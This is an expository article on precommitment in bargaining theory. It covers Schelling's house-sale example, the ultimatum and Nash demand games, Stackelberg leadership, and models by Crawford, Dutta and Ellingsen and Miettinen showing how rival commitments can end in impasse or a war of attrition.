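# Precommitment in bargaining: when an agent that can bind itself verifiably gains a first-mover advantage

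## The bargaining problem and what a commitment changes

In bargaining, parties who can gain from an agreement settle how to divide the gain. A union and an employer bargain over wages, two governments over tariffs, a buyer and a seller over the price of a house. A precommitment, or *commitment*, is an act by which a party removes or penalises some of its own later choices, usually the choice to accept less than a stated share. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have treated such acts as a source of bargaining power since the 1950s. They reason that if one party visibly cannot concede, the other must concede to reach an agreement.

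### A hundred units to divide

Two parties, A and B, can have 100 units between them if they agree on how to split them. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. The 100 units are the *surplus*, which is what the parties gain together by agreeing. What a party gets without an agreement is its *disagreement payoff*, here zero. Two firms that earn 20 each on their own and 140 together also have a surplus of 100, and their disagreement payoffs become zero if we count only what each earns above 20. Assume for now that A and B each care only about their own units, and that both know all of this.

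*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) begins from John Nash's 1950 definition of a bargaining situation as one in which two people can collaborate for mutual benefit "in more than one way". Splits of 50–50, 70–30 and 99–1 all leave both parties better off than no deal. The difficulty is that self-interest gives A and B a reason to agree on some split but doesn't determine which one.

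Suppose A insists on 60. B knows that A would take 55 rather than nothing, so B has a reason to hold out for 45. But A knows that B would take 40, or even 5, rather than nothing, so A also has a reason to hold out. At any division, at least one party would accept less if it had to, and the other knows it. As Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining*, "There is no resting place." What A should demand depends on what A thinks B will accept, which depends on what B thinks A will accept, and so on without end.

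For a long time economists attributed how parties divide a pie to "bargaining ability", a notion that Binmore and colleagues call vague. Nash instead listed conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) points out that two of those conditions are enough for a simple pie with two identical players. The players must divide the whole pie, and swapping their names must not change the result. Only a 50–50 split satisfies both. This is a good answer as long as the parties are in the same position, but one of them can change that by making a commitment.

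### What counts as a commitment

Schelling argued that bargainers can resolve the indeterminacy through tactics, in particular a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". A might remove its option to accept less than 80 units by sending an agent who can sign only for 80 or more, and staying out of the agent's reach until the deadline has passed. Or A might keep the option but attach a penalty to it, like Schelling's house buyer, who bets with a third party that he will not pay above a certain price.

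A penalty must be big enough to make A prefer no deal to a share below its demand. Suppose A signs an enforceable bond with an outsider, under which A forfeits 50 units if it accepts a share below 80. An offer of 51 still leaves A one unit better off than no deal, so B can offer 51 and expect A to take it. If the forfeit is 80, every share below 80 leaves A worse off than no deal, so A will stand by its demand for 80.

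A bluff changes at most what B believes. If A announces that it will refuse anything under 80 but does not bind itself, it can still accept less, and it does better to accept an offer of 30 than to refuse it. A warning is a true statement about incentives the speaker already has. If A must spend 30 units of its own to carry out the deal, and B doesn't know this, A can truthfully say that it will refuse any share below 30 without binding itself. Schelling classed the threat to fight if attacked as a warning, since the threatener would fight anyway. He was interested in commitments to acts that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to carry out when the time came, such as refusing an offer of 79 units. To make such a threat truthfully, the threatener must first create an incentive to carry it out.

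A promise is also a commitment, but one made to the other bargainer. If B must deliver its side of the deal today and A pays tomorrow, B needs some assurance that A will pay, and A benefits from being able to give it. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, without which nobody would lend to it. B could release A from the promise to pay, but has no reason to, because B wants the money. If A instead pledged to B that it would demand 80, the pledge would be worthless, because B would release A from it at once. A commitment to a demand must therefore be secured by something outside the bargain, such as a third party, a law, a reputation, or a mechanism that A cannot stop.

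A commitment also helps A only if B knows about it. Otherwise, A has given up flexibility and gained nothing. A commitment is *verifiable* when B can check for itself both what A has committed to and that the commitment binds. B may also have made a commitment. If A has bound itself to accept no less than 80 and B has bound itself to accept no less than 60, their demands add up to 140, and neither can lower its demand. This is an *impasse*, in which the parties fail to agree because they are bound to demands that together exceed the surplus. Both get zero, though both would prefer almost any of the agreements they have ruled out.

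### The ultimatum game

Two small games show how the order in which the parties move affects the outcome. In the *ultimatum game*, A proposes a division of the 100 units and B accepts or refuses. If B accepts, they divide the units that way. If B refuses, both get nothing and there is no further round.

The standard way to solve such a game is *backward induction*, which means working out what the last party to choose would do and then moving back one step. B moves last. If the parties can divide only whole units, B does better by accepting any offer of 1 or more, because rejecting it leaves B with 0. B is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of 0. A can foresee this, so it offers 1 unit and keeps 99, or offers 0 and keeps everything if it expects an indifferent B to accept. This result applies to parties who care only about their own units, but people in laboratory experiments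 often refuse small offers.

The solution is stricter than a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing only its own strategy. The ultimatum game has many Nash equilibria. Suppose B plans to refuse anything below 40, and A, expecting this, offers 40. A would get nothing by offering less, and B cannot get more than 40 by changing its plan while A's offer stays the same. These strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, with a 60–40 split. But if A did offer 10, B would have to choose between 10 and nothing, so it would have no reason to carry out its plan.

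The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced the *subgame perfect equilibrium* to exclude plans of this kind. It requires each party's plan to be its best choice at every point the game could reach, including points the parties do not expect to reach. B's plan to refuse 10 fails this test. Binmore and colleagues adopt Selten's concept because an opponent can dismiss a threat as "mere bombast" unless the threatener would want to carry it out. Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) traces the interest that Selten and others took in such problems to Schelling's work on how people can bind themselves to threats and promises.

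A commitment can turn an empty threat into one that passes Selten's test. Suppose that before A makes its proposal, B lets A see it sign a bond that makes B forfeit 40 units if it accepts less than 40. B now does better to refuse an offer of 10, since accepting would leave it 30 units down. A therefore has to offer 40 to get a deal. B could also have set its minimum at 99, with an equal forfeit, and left A with 1. A still makes the only offer, but B is the *first mover* in the relevant sense, because A knows of B's commitment before A has bound itself.

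The proposer's 99 units in the plain ultimatum game likewise come from a commitment, which the rules impose by preventing A from making another offer. Binmore and colleagues observe that models in which only one side makes offers give that side all the bargaining power, so they study a procedure in which A and B take turns and delay hurts both. If the surplus loses a tenth of its value with each refusal, the only subgame perfect equilibrium gives A, who proposes first, about 53 units and B about 47, and B accepts at once. (The proposer's share is 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the fraction of the value that survives a round, here 0.9.) Proposing first gives A only about three units more than an even split, so nearly all of the ultimatum proposer's advantage comes from being unable to make another offer.

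### The Nash demand game

In the *Nash demand game*, A and B each write down a demand without seeing the other's, so neither goes first. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each party gets what it demanded; otherwise both get nothing.

Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing its demand alone. If A demands 70 and B demands 30, for example, A would get nothing by demanding more, because the total would exceed 100, and would get less by demanding less. The same holds for B, and for both players at every other pair that adds up to 100. In whole units there are 101 such pairs, from 100–0 to 0–100. Subgame perfection does not help choose among them, because there is no later stage at which to test either player's plan.

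Other equilibria are worse. If both parties demand 100, both get nothing, and neither can gain by changing only its own demand. Rasmusen also notes equilibria in which the parties randomise, for instance between demanding 30 and demanding 70. Each is willing to randomise only if the other demands 70 with probability 4/7. Both then demand 70, and get nothing, about one time in three. Each party receives 30 units on average, so an average of 40 of the 100 units are wasted.

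Myerson defends Nash equilibrium by arguing that the parties could not all believe a prediction that is not an equilibrium, because at least one of them would then want to act differently. This rules out the forecast that A and B will each demand 60, but it does not help to choose among the 101 divisions. Schelling suggested that the parties choose by relying on something outside the payoffs, such as a custom, a precedent or a conspicuous number, that leads both to expect that they will both settle on the same division. Myerson notes that Schelling discussed a version of this game in which each player demands between 0 and 100 dollars.

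Now suppose A writes down its demand first, where B can see it and A cannot change it. If A demands 99, B's best reply is 1. Schelling called first commitment "a kind of 'first move'". Here, changing the order of events and what B knows reduces a hundred-odd possible divisions to the one A likes, and in effect turns the demand game into the ultimatum game.

### Leaders and followers

The idea of a first-mover advantage is older than the theory of bargaining. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, analysed a market in which one of two firms, the leader, sets its output before the other. The follower does best to produce less than it otherwise would, because the leader has already taken part of the market. The leader anticipates this and produces more. Game theorists now use the term "Stackelberg leader" for a player in any game who can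 commit to a course of action that the other player observes before moving.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a small example. The leader chooses Up or Down, and the follower chooses Left or Right. Each cell of the table shows the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays Up, which gives it one unit more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so both get 1. If the leader can first commit to Down, the follower does better with Right, and the leader gets 2. The leader gains by binding itself to a move it would otherwise never make. Once the follower has settled on Right, the leader would still prefer to switch back to Up and get 3, so merely announcing Down achieves nothing. Conitzer requires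 that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees the commitment before acting.

In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that when the leader may also commit to randomising between moves, its equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as in the game with simultaneous moves. The theorem compares the leader's payoffs in the two games, so it does not establish that leaders do better than followers. It also assumes that the follower always chooses a best reply to what the leader has done. That assumption is fairly safe in a market, but in the division of 100 units it means that B would accept an offer of 1 unit, which is a large part of what is in dispute.

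### The claim and four views of it

The claim is that if A can commit before B does, irrevocably and in a way B can verify, to accept nothing below a stated share of the 100 units, then B can only choose between that division and no deal, and A gets its share even if it is close to the whole. Some accept this and conclude that the first party to commit takes almost the entire surplus. Critics respond that B can usually commit too, so both parties will bind themselves to incompatible demands and get nothing. Others agree that both will commit but hold that rival commitments can settle on a division, particularly when each party can make what it commits to depend on what the other commits to. Still others deny that B must give way, because B can adopt a policy of refusing lopsided demands, and if A foresees the refusal, it has no reason to make such demands.

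## The view that the first to commit takes almost the whole surplus

The case for this view comes mainly from Schelling's 1956 essay, and his central example is the sale of a house.

### The house and the bet

A buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows this. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has little reason to believe him, because the buyer would still gain $3,000 by paying $17,000. Schelling suggested that the buyer should make his claim true, since it is easier to prove something true than something false.

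The buyer could do this by making the house worth less to himself. If he wants it because it is near his business, he could move the business, and the house might then be worth only $16,000 to him. But he would gain nothing by buying it at that price. He needs a way to make paying more than $16,000 unattractive while the house stays worth $20,000 to him.

A buyer can bind himself by making an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house. He forfeits $5,000 if he pays more and nothing if he doesn't buy the house.

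| Outcome | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Buys at $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Buys at $16,001 | $3,999 | −$1,001 |
| Buys at $17,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |
| Buys at $19,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 |

With the bet in place, paying one dollar over the limit leaves the buyer $1,001 worse off than walking away, and higher prices are worse still. He will therefore refuse any price above the limit, and the seller can work this out from the terms of the bet.

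The penalty has to exceed what the buyer would still gain by conceding. If the house is worth *v* to him and his limit is *p*, a price just over the limit would gain him almost *v* − *p*, so a penalty of *v* − *p* or more will hold him to it. Here *v* − *p* is $4,000, so the $5,000 forfeit is enough. A lower limit needs a bigger penalty. To hold himself to $12,000, the buyer would have to stake at least $8,000.

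A penalty that is too small can do more harm than good, as A's forfeit of 50 units did in the earlier example. If the buyer stood to forfeit only $3,000, the seller could hold out for $16,999, and the buyer would still gain one dollar after paying the forfeit. But a large penalty costs the buyer nothing if it works, because he never pays it. For the same reason, Schelling observed, a deterrent threat cannot be too large unless its size makes it hard to believe.

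### What the other party can still do

Before the bet, the seller can hold out for $19,000, hoping the buyer will raise his offer. After it, the buyer won't raise his offer however long the seller waits or argues, so the seller can only sell for $16,000 or keep the house.

Schelling compared the seller's position to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". One party to an accident may lose the power to prevent it before the other does. If one driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other driver realises this, the other driver has to yield. Similarly, when legislators attach a rider to a bill at the end of a session, the President has to accept the rider or go without the bill. In each case the party that can still choose has to avert the loss for both.

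If the seller answers with a bet of his own that binds him to refuse anything below $19,000, he only guarantees that there is no sale. Schelling said much the same about threats. The time to be stubborn, or out of town, is before the other party commits itself, because a counter-threat against someone who can no longer back down only makes the damage certain. The first commitment may even make the second impossible. In a footnote, Schelling imagined giving the right of way in traffic to the first driver to become fully and visibly insured against a collision. That driver has no reason to avoid an accident, and no company will insure the other driver.

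### The best demand

The buyer's limit of $16,000 was arbitrary. Suppose the seller would accept anything above $15,000 rather than keep the house. Selling at $16,000 leaves him $1,000 better off, which is more than the buyer needed to give him. The buyer could have set his limit at $15,001, and the same $5,000 forfeit would have held him to it.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and A binds itself to accept no less than *x*. B gets 100 − *x* if it accepts and its disagreement payoff, *d*, if it refuses, so it accepts if 100 − *x* is greater than *d*. Each unit A adds to its demand gives A one more unit, until the demand is so high that B refuses and A gets only its own disagreement payoff. A's best demand is therefore the largest one that still leaves B better off than no deal, which in whole units is 99 − *d*.

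If both disagreement payoffs are zero, A demands 99 and B gets 1, as in the ultimatum game. This holds even if B makes the offers. *Commitment in sequential bargaining*, an experimental study, notes that a responder who alone can commit in advance has the same incentives as the proposer in an ultimatum game.

Now suppose that without a deal A would have 10 units and B would have 25, and that with a deal they would still have 100 in total. The surplus is then 65.

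| Disagreement payoffs (A, B) | First to commit | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | A | 99 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | B | 1 | 99 |
| 10, 25 | A | 74 | 26 |
| 10, 25 | B | 11 | 89 |

With disagreement payoffs of 10 for A and 25 for B, whoever commits first gains 64 of the 65 units of surplus and leaves the other party a gain of 1. A's own disagreement payoff doesn't affect what it should demand. It would demand 74 even if that payoff were zero, although it would then need a larger penalty to hold itself to the demand. The payoff of 10 protects A only if B commits first. Committing first rather than second is worth 63 units to either party, so the order matters much more here than the 15-unit difference between their disagreement payoffs.

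This calculation assumes that A knows what B would have without a deal. If A demands 75 or more, B refuses, and A gets 10 instead of 74. If A asks for one unit too few, it loses only that unit, so an uncertain A should leave some margin. Suppose A thinks there are three chances in four that B's disagreement payoff is 25 and one chance in four that it is 35. A demand of 74 succeeds only in the first case and gives A 58 units on average. A demand of 64 succeeds in both cases and gives A 64 for certain. Demanding 74 is better only if A is more than 84 per cent sure of the lower figure. B can therefore get a larger share if, before A commits, it can make its alternatives look better than they are.

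Schelling also described a contract that would let the first mover collect nearly the whole surplus in advance. His example has two firms that can trade only with each other, but the contract also works when A and B are dividing 100 units and each gets nothing if they disagree. A promises an outsider 98 units if A and B reach any agreement, and the outsider pays A 97 units now for this promise. A then gains from an agreement only if its share is above 98, so it demands 99, and B accepts the remaining 1. A pays the outsider 98 and ends up with 98 units in total, and the outsider makes a profit of 1. The outsider buys the promise because it expects B to give in. The arrangement fails if B can reach the outsider and press it to give up its claim.

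### A culture in which words bind

Bets and royalty contracts depend on courts, witnesses and willing outsiders. To set these practical problems aside, Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely and everyone knows it. He concluded that in such a culture "the commitment (i.e., the first offer) wins." If the buyer first says "$16,000, cross my heart", the seller can only accept or refuse, and he accepts. If the seller first says "$19,000, cross my heart", the buyer pays $19,000. The house is worth the same to each of them either way, so the $3,000 difference in price depends only on who spoke first.

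Even there, the parties must be able to hear each other. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives.

He then supposed that only some people belong to the cult that treats the words as binding, and that everyone knows who the members are. If the buyer is a member and the seller is not, the buyer's $16,000 is a final offer, while the seller's $19,000 is only an opening position. The buyer doesn't need to speak first, because the seller can't make a binding offer. Committing first matters only when both people can bind themselves.

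The advantage remains when the parties do not know each other's limits. Each then begins by trying to discover the other's limit while misrepresenting its own. But only a party that can bind itself can create a new limit instead of just making claims about the one it has. Schelling wrote that commitments, for all practical purposes, permanently change the "true" limits.

Real bargainers also differ in how well they can bind themselves. A union that negotiates with many employers can convincingly say that conceding to one would weaken it with the others, while a single-plant employer that deals only with that union has no similar claim to make. This gives the union something to stake on its demand that the employer lacks, even if the employer is richer and better able to survive a strike.

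### Weakness as strength

Schelling argued that the qualities people usually think of as bargaining power, namely wealth, intelligence, physical strength and the ability to withstand losses, can be handicaps. A man who knocks on a door and threatens to stab himself unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A government that cannot collect taxes or control its balance of payments may receive aid that other countries would deny it if it could manage its own resources.

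In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalled arriving at this idea as a graduate student, when he had been reading reviews of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) but not the book itself. He then spent five years in Europe and Washington working on foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he repeatedly saw the idea at work. He wrote it up after moving to Yale in 1953.

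Two of his examples show how a negotiator can gain by having less authority. In the first, a union wants a wage of $2 and expects management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, union officials stir up the members and persuade them that the company could afford $2, and perhaps even that negotiators who accept much less must be incompetent. The officials then cannot settle for much less than $2, either because they no longer control the members or because they would lose their positions. If they had kept the authority to settle at $1.60, management could have held to that figure and expected them to sign. Now management faces a strike that the union's leaders cannot prevent.

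The other example is the United States government negotiating over tariffs or the uses of foreign aid. If the executive branch is free to make the best deal it can, its partners may believe that it would rather concede a disputed point than let the talks collapse. If a statute fixes its position, and Congress will evidently not meet again in time to change the law, the negotiators cannot concede the point, and their partners can check that both conditions hold.

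The union officials weaken themselves on purpose, while negotiators may inherit a restrictive statute that legislators passed for other reasons. Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, defines pre-commitment as an explicit choice to restrict one's future actions, and sets aside commitments that arise as a by-product of earlier actions. The distinction helps explain why a party is bound, but the other side's best reply depends only on whether that party can still concede.

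Weakness can help a party by making it unable to concede, but being desperate for a deal doesn't help if the party can still accept a bad one. A buyer who has nowhere else to live and is free to pay $19,000 is in a poor position. He would be in a strong position if he were instead an agent whose board had authorised only $16,000 and could not meet again for months, provided the seller knew this.

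### What the argument needs

The conclusion that A takes almost everything depends on five conditions.

1. A commits before B does. If B has already bound itself to accept no less than 60, a commitment by A to 99 gets A nothing, and A does better to take 40.
2. B learns of the commitment, and understands that it binds, before B binds itself. Otherwise B may commit to an incompatible demand without knowing it.
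3. The commitment cannot be undone. In the house sale, the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.
4. A is a necessary party, so that there is no surplus without A's consent. If B can produce the same 100 units with someone else, a demand for 99 sends B elsewhere. Where several parties are necessary, each of them can hold out in the same way.
5. B prefers a little to nothing. Schelling allowed for a seller so enraged by the bet that he "withholds the house in sheer spite".

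In the "cross my heart" culture, the rules guarantee the third condition and nearly guarantee the second. Elsewhere, all five conditions must already hold or the parties must bring them about, so we can be no more confident in the conclusion than in the least certain condition.

The conditions can also hold only in part. *Commitment Tactics* (Muthoo 1999) uses the union example to introduce commitments that a party can revoke but would lose something by revoking. If the officials would lose some standing by signing for $1.80 but would keep their jobs, management may be able to push them to $1.80, though perhaps not to $1.60. A partial commitment like this can increase a party's share without giving it almost the whole surplus.

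### Schelling's cautions

Schelling called the bet in his house example artificial, and said that whether a buyer can find an effective device depends on who the parties are, where they live and what the law will enforce. He found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, only many partial ways, most of which are ambiguous, unsure or only occasionally available. He therefore thought that in most real cases, who can commit, how, and whether the other side will recognize the commitment are empirical questions.

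He warned, drawing on his own examples, that commitments are hard to establish and that neither party may know exactly how strong one is. Both sides may be able to commit, though rarely with equal ease. A democratic government may be able to tie itself to public opinion in a way that a totalitarian one cannot, or the reverse. A party may also commit to a position that the other cannot meet, and the negotiation then breaks down.

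Two of his other remarks suggest limits on how much the first mover can take. The first is that a commitment usually has to rest on a principle or a round number. A union can plausibly bind itself to $2, or to a rule such as profit sharing, but a firm commitment to $2.07½ is hard to imagine, because the other side would ask why it could not be $2.02¼. A first mover who wants 99 units out of 100 needs a reason for stopping at 99, and without one may have to settle for a demand it can defend. The second is that, outside some buying and selling, there are commonly limits on which outcomes the parties can accept, so the worst outcome B is free to accept may be much better for B than no deal. If law or custom rules out any share below 30, for example, A can commit to 70 but cannot get 99.

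The examples are fairly weak evidence. Schelling offered them to suggest that the tactic is relevant, and admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator is using it deliberately, intuitively or by accident. For example, union officials may stir up their members simply because they share the members' anger. The examples make it plausible that negotiators gain by limiting their own authority, but they do not show how often this works or how much of the surplus they gain.

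### Usher's assessment

The economist Dan Usher accepted the logic of the argument half a century later. In *Mysterious Bargaining*, Usher (2008) used it to criticise models in which two parties take turns making offers, objecting that neither party can declare that it will never take less than a given share. Suppose the rules would give one party 10 per cent and the other 90 per cent. If only the first party can commit itself, for instance by contracting to pay an outsider a large sum should it accept less than 60 per cent, it can take 60 per cent, or any other share by the same means, despite its apparent weakness in the original game.

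But Usher doubted that this view amounts to a theory of who gets what. He wrote that most of the surplus may go to whoever first commits and communicates the commitment, but that it is "virtually impossible to say *a priori*" who that will be. He also noted that Schelling's essay contains no formal prediction of how bargainers will divide a surplus. The claim explains very little if an observer can identify the first mover only after seeing who won.

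One reply is that the claim is conditional on A having committed first, and in some settings an observer can tell in advance who is able to do so. A member of the "cross my heart" cult will beat a non-member, and a delegation bound by statute has an advantage over one with full discretion. The claim also makes a prediction when nobody knows who will be first. With disagreement payoffs of 10 and 25, the parties should end up at 74–26 or 11–89, or fail to agree if both have committed. A settlement near 42–58, which divides the surplus about equally, would be a sign that at least one of the five conditions did not hold. The view can therefore be tested, although a defender can easily protect it by always blaming a missing condition.

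Usher also pointed out that a reputation for toughness can hurt a bargainer. Standing firm today may persuade later opponents to concede, but people avoid going into business with a partner they expect to be rigid whenever interests conflict. A party therefore wants to seem accommodating before others join it and unyielding afterwards. This hardly matters in the house sale, since the buyer and seller need never meet again. But when firms choose their partners, a firm known for committing to 99 units may find that nobody will do business with it.

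Another difficulty is that when both parties can bind themselves, each has a reason to commit before the other does and before learning what the other has done. Usher observed that this may lead to an impasse.

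## The view that commitment open to both sides ends in deadlock

Economists had been studying this worry formally for a quarter of a century when Usher raised it. In Schelling's house sale, the buyer makes his bet before the seller thinks of making one. Vincent Crawford, an American economist, worked out what happens when both parties can try to bind themselves at the same time and neither is sure of succeeding.

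### Crawford's model

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) splits bargaining into two stages. In the first, A and B simultaneously decide whether to attempt a commitment and, if so, what share to demand. If their demands fit within the surplus, they have a deal. If not, in the second stage each decides, again simultaneously, whether to stand by its demand or back down and accept the other's offer.

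A party that backs down incurs a *concession cost*, which is whatever it loses besides the share it gives up. Each party learns its own cost, but not the other's, after it makes its demand and before the second stage. A union leader who has promised the members $2 may discover only later whether they would throw him out for signing at $1.80. Crawford found the model too hard to solve when the cost could take any value, so he concentrated on the case in which it is either zero or so high that the party will never back down. An attempt to commit is then a gamble in which each party hopes that its own cost will be prohibitive and the other's will be zero.

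Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reproduced Crawford's result in an easier version. Crawford fixed in advance what the parties get if both back down, whereas in Dutta's version each gets what the other offered it, plus half of what is left. Suppose there are 100 units to divide and each party has a 40 per cent chance of facing a prohibitive cost of backing down. In one equilibrium, A and B each demand 70 and so offer each other 30.

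If A's cost of backing down is prohibitive, A stands firm. If the cost is zero, A can back down and get 30 if B stands firm, or 50 if B also backs down (30 plus half of the remaining 40). B backs down six times in ten, so A averages 42. If A stands firm instead, it gets 70 if B backs down and nothing otherwise, which also averages 42. A therefore loses nothing by backing down when its cost is zero, and the same is true of B. They reach an impasse only when both costs are prohibitive, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

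Both parties would prefer to split the 100 units evenly, but neither gains by changing its opening demand, given what the other is doing. A could avoid the risk by asking for only 30, but would then get 30 instead of an average of 42. If A asks for more than 70, B stands firm whatever its cost, and A averages only 18.

An agreement to demand 50 each would not hold either. If B demands 50 and A raises its demand to 75, there are four possible results.

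| What the parties learn | Chance | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A cannot back down | 24% | 75 | 25 |
| Only B cannot back down | 24% | 50 | 50 |
| Both can back down | 36% | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Neither can back down | 16% | 0 | 0 |

A averages 52.5 units, more than the 50 it would get by keeping to the even split, while B's average falls to 31.5. Crawford found that when prohibitive costs are unlikely enough, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. In Dutta's version, this holds whenever the chance of prohibitive costs is below one half, because each party is then more likely to be bound alone than together with the other. Above one half, being bound together is more likely, and compatible demands can be stable.

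Crawford's result is weaker than the word "deadlock" suggests. Where the risk of impasse is unavoidable, each commitment is more likely to fail than to hold, so both hold less than a quarter of the time. The model also assumes that neither party can see the other's cost of backing down. Such private information often prevents agreement in bargaining models without commitment, so it could explain the impasse instead.

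### When commitments almost always hold

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen removed the secrecy and found a much larger problem. In their model, making a commitment costs a little, as hiring a lawyer or holding a rally would, and both parties know how likely an attempt is to succeed. Most of their results rely on *iterated strict dominance*, which means deleting every strategy that does worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does, then repeating the process with the remaining strategies until no more can be deleted.

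In the first case, commitments never fail. A and B have 100 units to divide, a commitment costs 1 unit, and if both wait, they split the surplus equally. A party that has not bound itself is assumed to accept even zero, which keeps the numbers round.

A commitment to 50 or less is always worse than waiting. If B waits, A gets 50 by waiting too, and if B has committed, A can take whatever B's demand leaves. Either way, A avoids the cost of committing. Both parties therefore rule out these commitments, and any two remaining demands are incompatible. A then has no reason to commit to 80 rather than 100, because 100 earns more if B waits and both demands fail if B commits. Each party is left with either committing to 100 or waiting.

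The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one party commits and the other waits, and the party that commits gets everything. In the third, each party randomises. With these numbers, each commits 98 per cent of the time, because only at that rate do committing and waiting have the same average payoff, 1 unit. Both therefore commit, and conflict follows, about 96 per cent of the time, which wastes almost the whole surplus. Lowering the cost of commitment to half a unit makes this worse, because each party then commits 99 per cent of the time and conflict rises to 98 per cent.

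The small cost removes the harmless commitments. If commitments were free, A and B could each commit to 50, and neither would want to change. When commitments have a cost, A would rather let B commit to 50 and take the other 50 without paying, but if A waits, B should commit to 100. Ellingsen and Miettinen got similar results with free commitments by using a weaker form of dominance, which also deletes strategies that are sometimes worse than another and never better.

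Now suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, and a party whose attempt fails is in the same position as one that waited. If *q* = 0.9 and both parties try for everything, the possible results are as follows.

| Whose commitment holds | Chance | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| Only A's | 9% | 100 | 0 |
| Only B's | 9% | 0 | 100 |
| Neither | 1% | 50 | 50 |

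If both parties attempt to commit, A averages 9.5 units, or 8.5 after the cost of the attempt. In general, each party gets (1 − *q*²)/2 of the surplus minus that cost, where *q* is the probability that an attempt holds. If A waits while B makes the attempt, B's commitment holds nine times in ten and leaves A with nothing. A gets 50 the other time, so waiting is worth only 5 units, or (1 − *q*)/2 of the surplus. If B waits, A averages 94 units after the cost by making the attempt, compared with 50 by waiting. Each party therefore does best by trying for everything, whatever the other does, and they reach an impasse with probability *q*², here 81 per cent, even though each would get 50 if both waited.

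Commitment that holds nine times in ten is worse here than perfect commitment, which permits the two outcomes in which one side takes everything and nothing is wasted. If B's commitment is certain to hold, A gets nothing whether or not it commits, so it may as well give in and save the cost of committing. But if B's commitment fails one time in ten, A can gain by trying to commit too. B's attempt fails while A's holds 9 per cent of the time, and A then gets 50 units more than if it had given in. The average gain is only 4.5 units, but that is more than the cost of trying. So both parties try for this small gain, and together they lose 81 units on average. A party that didn't know which side it would be on would much prefer perfect commitment, which would give it an even chance of getting everything.

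The result holds only if the cost is small compared with that prize. At a cost of 1 unit, it holds as long as an attempt succeeds between about 2 and 98 per cent of the time. Above that range, the prize is worth less than the cost of the attempt, and the three outcomes of the perfect case return. The result depends less on the equal split. If A would get 70 of the 100 units when neither party is bound, A gains 2.7 units by making the attempt and B gains 6.3, so both still make it, although the party that expects to do well when neither is bound has less reason to.

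Miettinen writes that the key finding of recent research on commitment between fully informed bargainers is that waste may be unavoidable when commitments are costly and uncertain to succeed. According to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023), the problem can also grow with the number of parties whose consent a deal requires.

### Why a commitment would fail

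The 2008 model's result depends on what happens when a commitment fails. In that model, chance decides whether a party can still hold to its demand, and the odds don't depend on the size of the demand or on anything the other party does. In an earlier draft of his paper, Dutta objected that it is easy to imagine a device that forces a party to stick to its demand, but hard to see why a device would sometimes force it to back down. A low concession cost allows a party to back down but doesn't force it to. If both parties have low costs and one backs down, the other has good reason to stand firm.

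Dutta thought this was why the model produces impasse so readily. If a greedier demand made it harder for the other side to concede, asking for everything would be self-defeating. In his own model, where concession costs can take intermediate values and both parties come to know them almost exactly, impasse disappears under fairly broad conditions.

Miettinen and Vanberg give an example that fits the 2008 assumption better. Negotiators usually justify a position before they commit to it, and events can undermine the justification. A country might bind itself to the principle that each state's climate measures should be proportional to its net emissions per head, and then learn from new research that its own emissions per head are much higher than it had thought, which gives its negotiators an excuse to reconsider. Whether such an excuse arises is a matter of luck and does not depend on what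 the other side does. If negotiators instead lose votes or face by retreating, the loss probably depends on how much they asked for and how much they give up, and the case for inevitable deadlock is weaker.

Whether deadlock occurs also depends on when the parties can commit. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes the clash as potentially unavoidable if the parties can attempt commitments only before negotiations begin. In the 2008 model, each party has one attempt and makes it without seeing the other's. If B could see that A's commitment had held before deciding whether to attempt its own, B would be in the same position as Schelling's seller and would concede.

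### Commitments that decay

A permanent impasse is an odd prediction for many disputes, since most strikes end. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, extended their analysis to bargaining with no final round. Commitments in this model lapse at random, and a party can then make a new one. They found just one possible outcome in equilibria where behaviour depends only on the current situation, such as who is now bound to what.

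It is a *war of attrition*, a contest in which each side bears a continuing loss in the hope that the other will give up first. A and B begin by committing to incompatible demands, and they don't agree until one of the commitments lapses.

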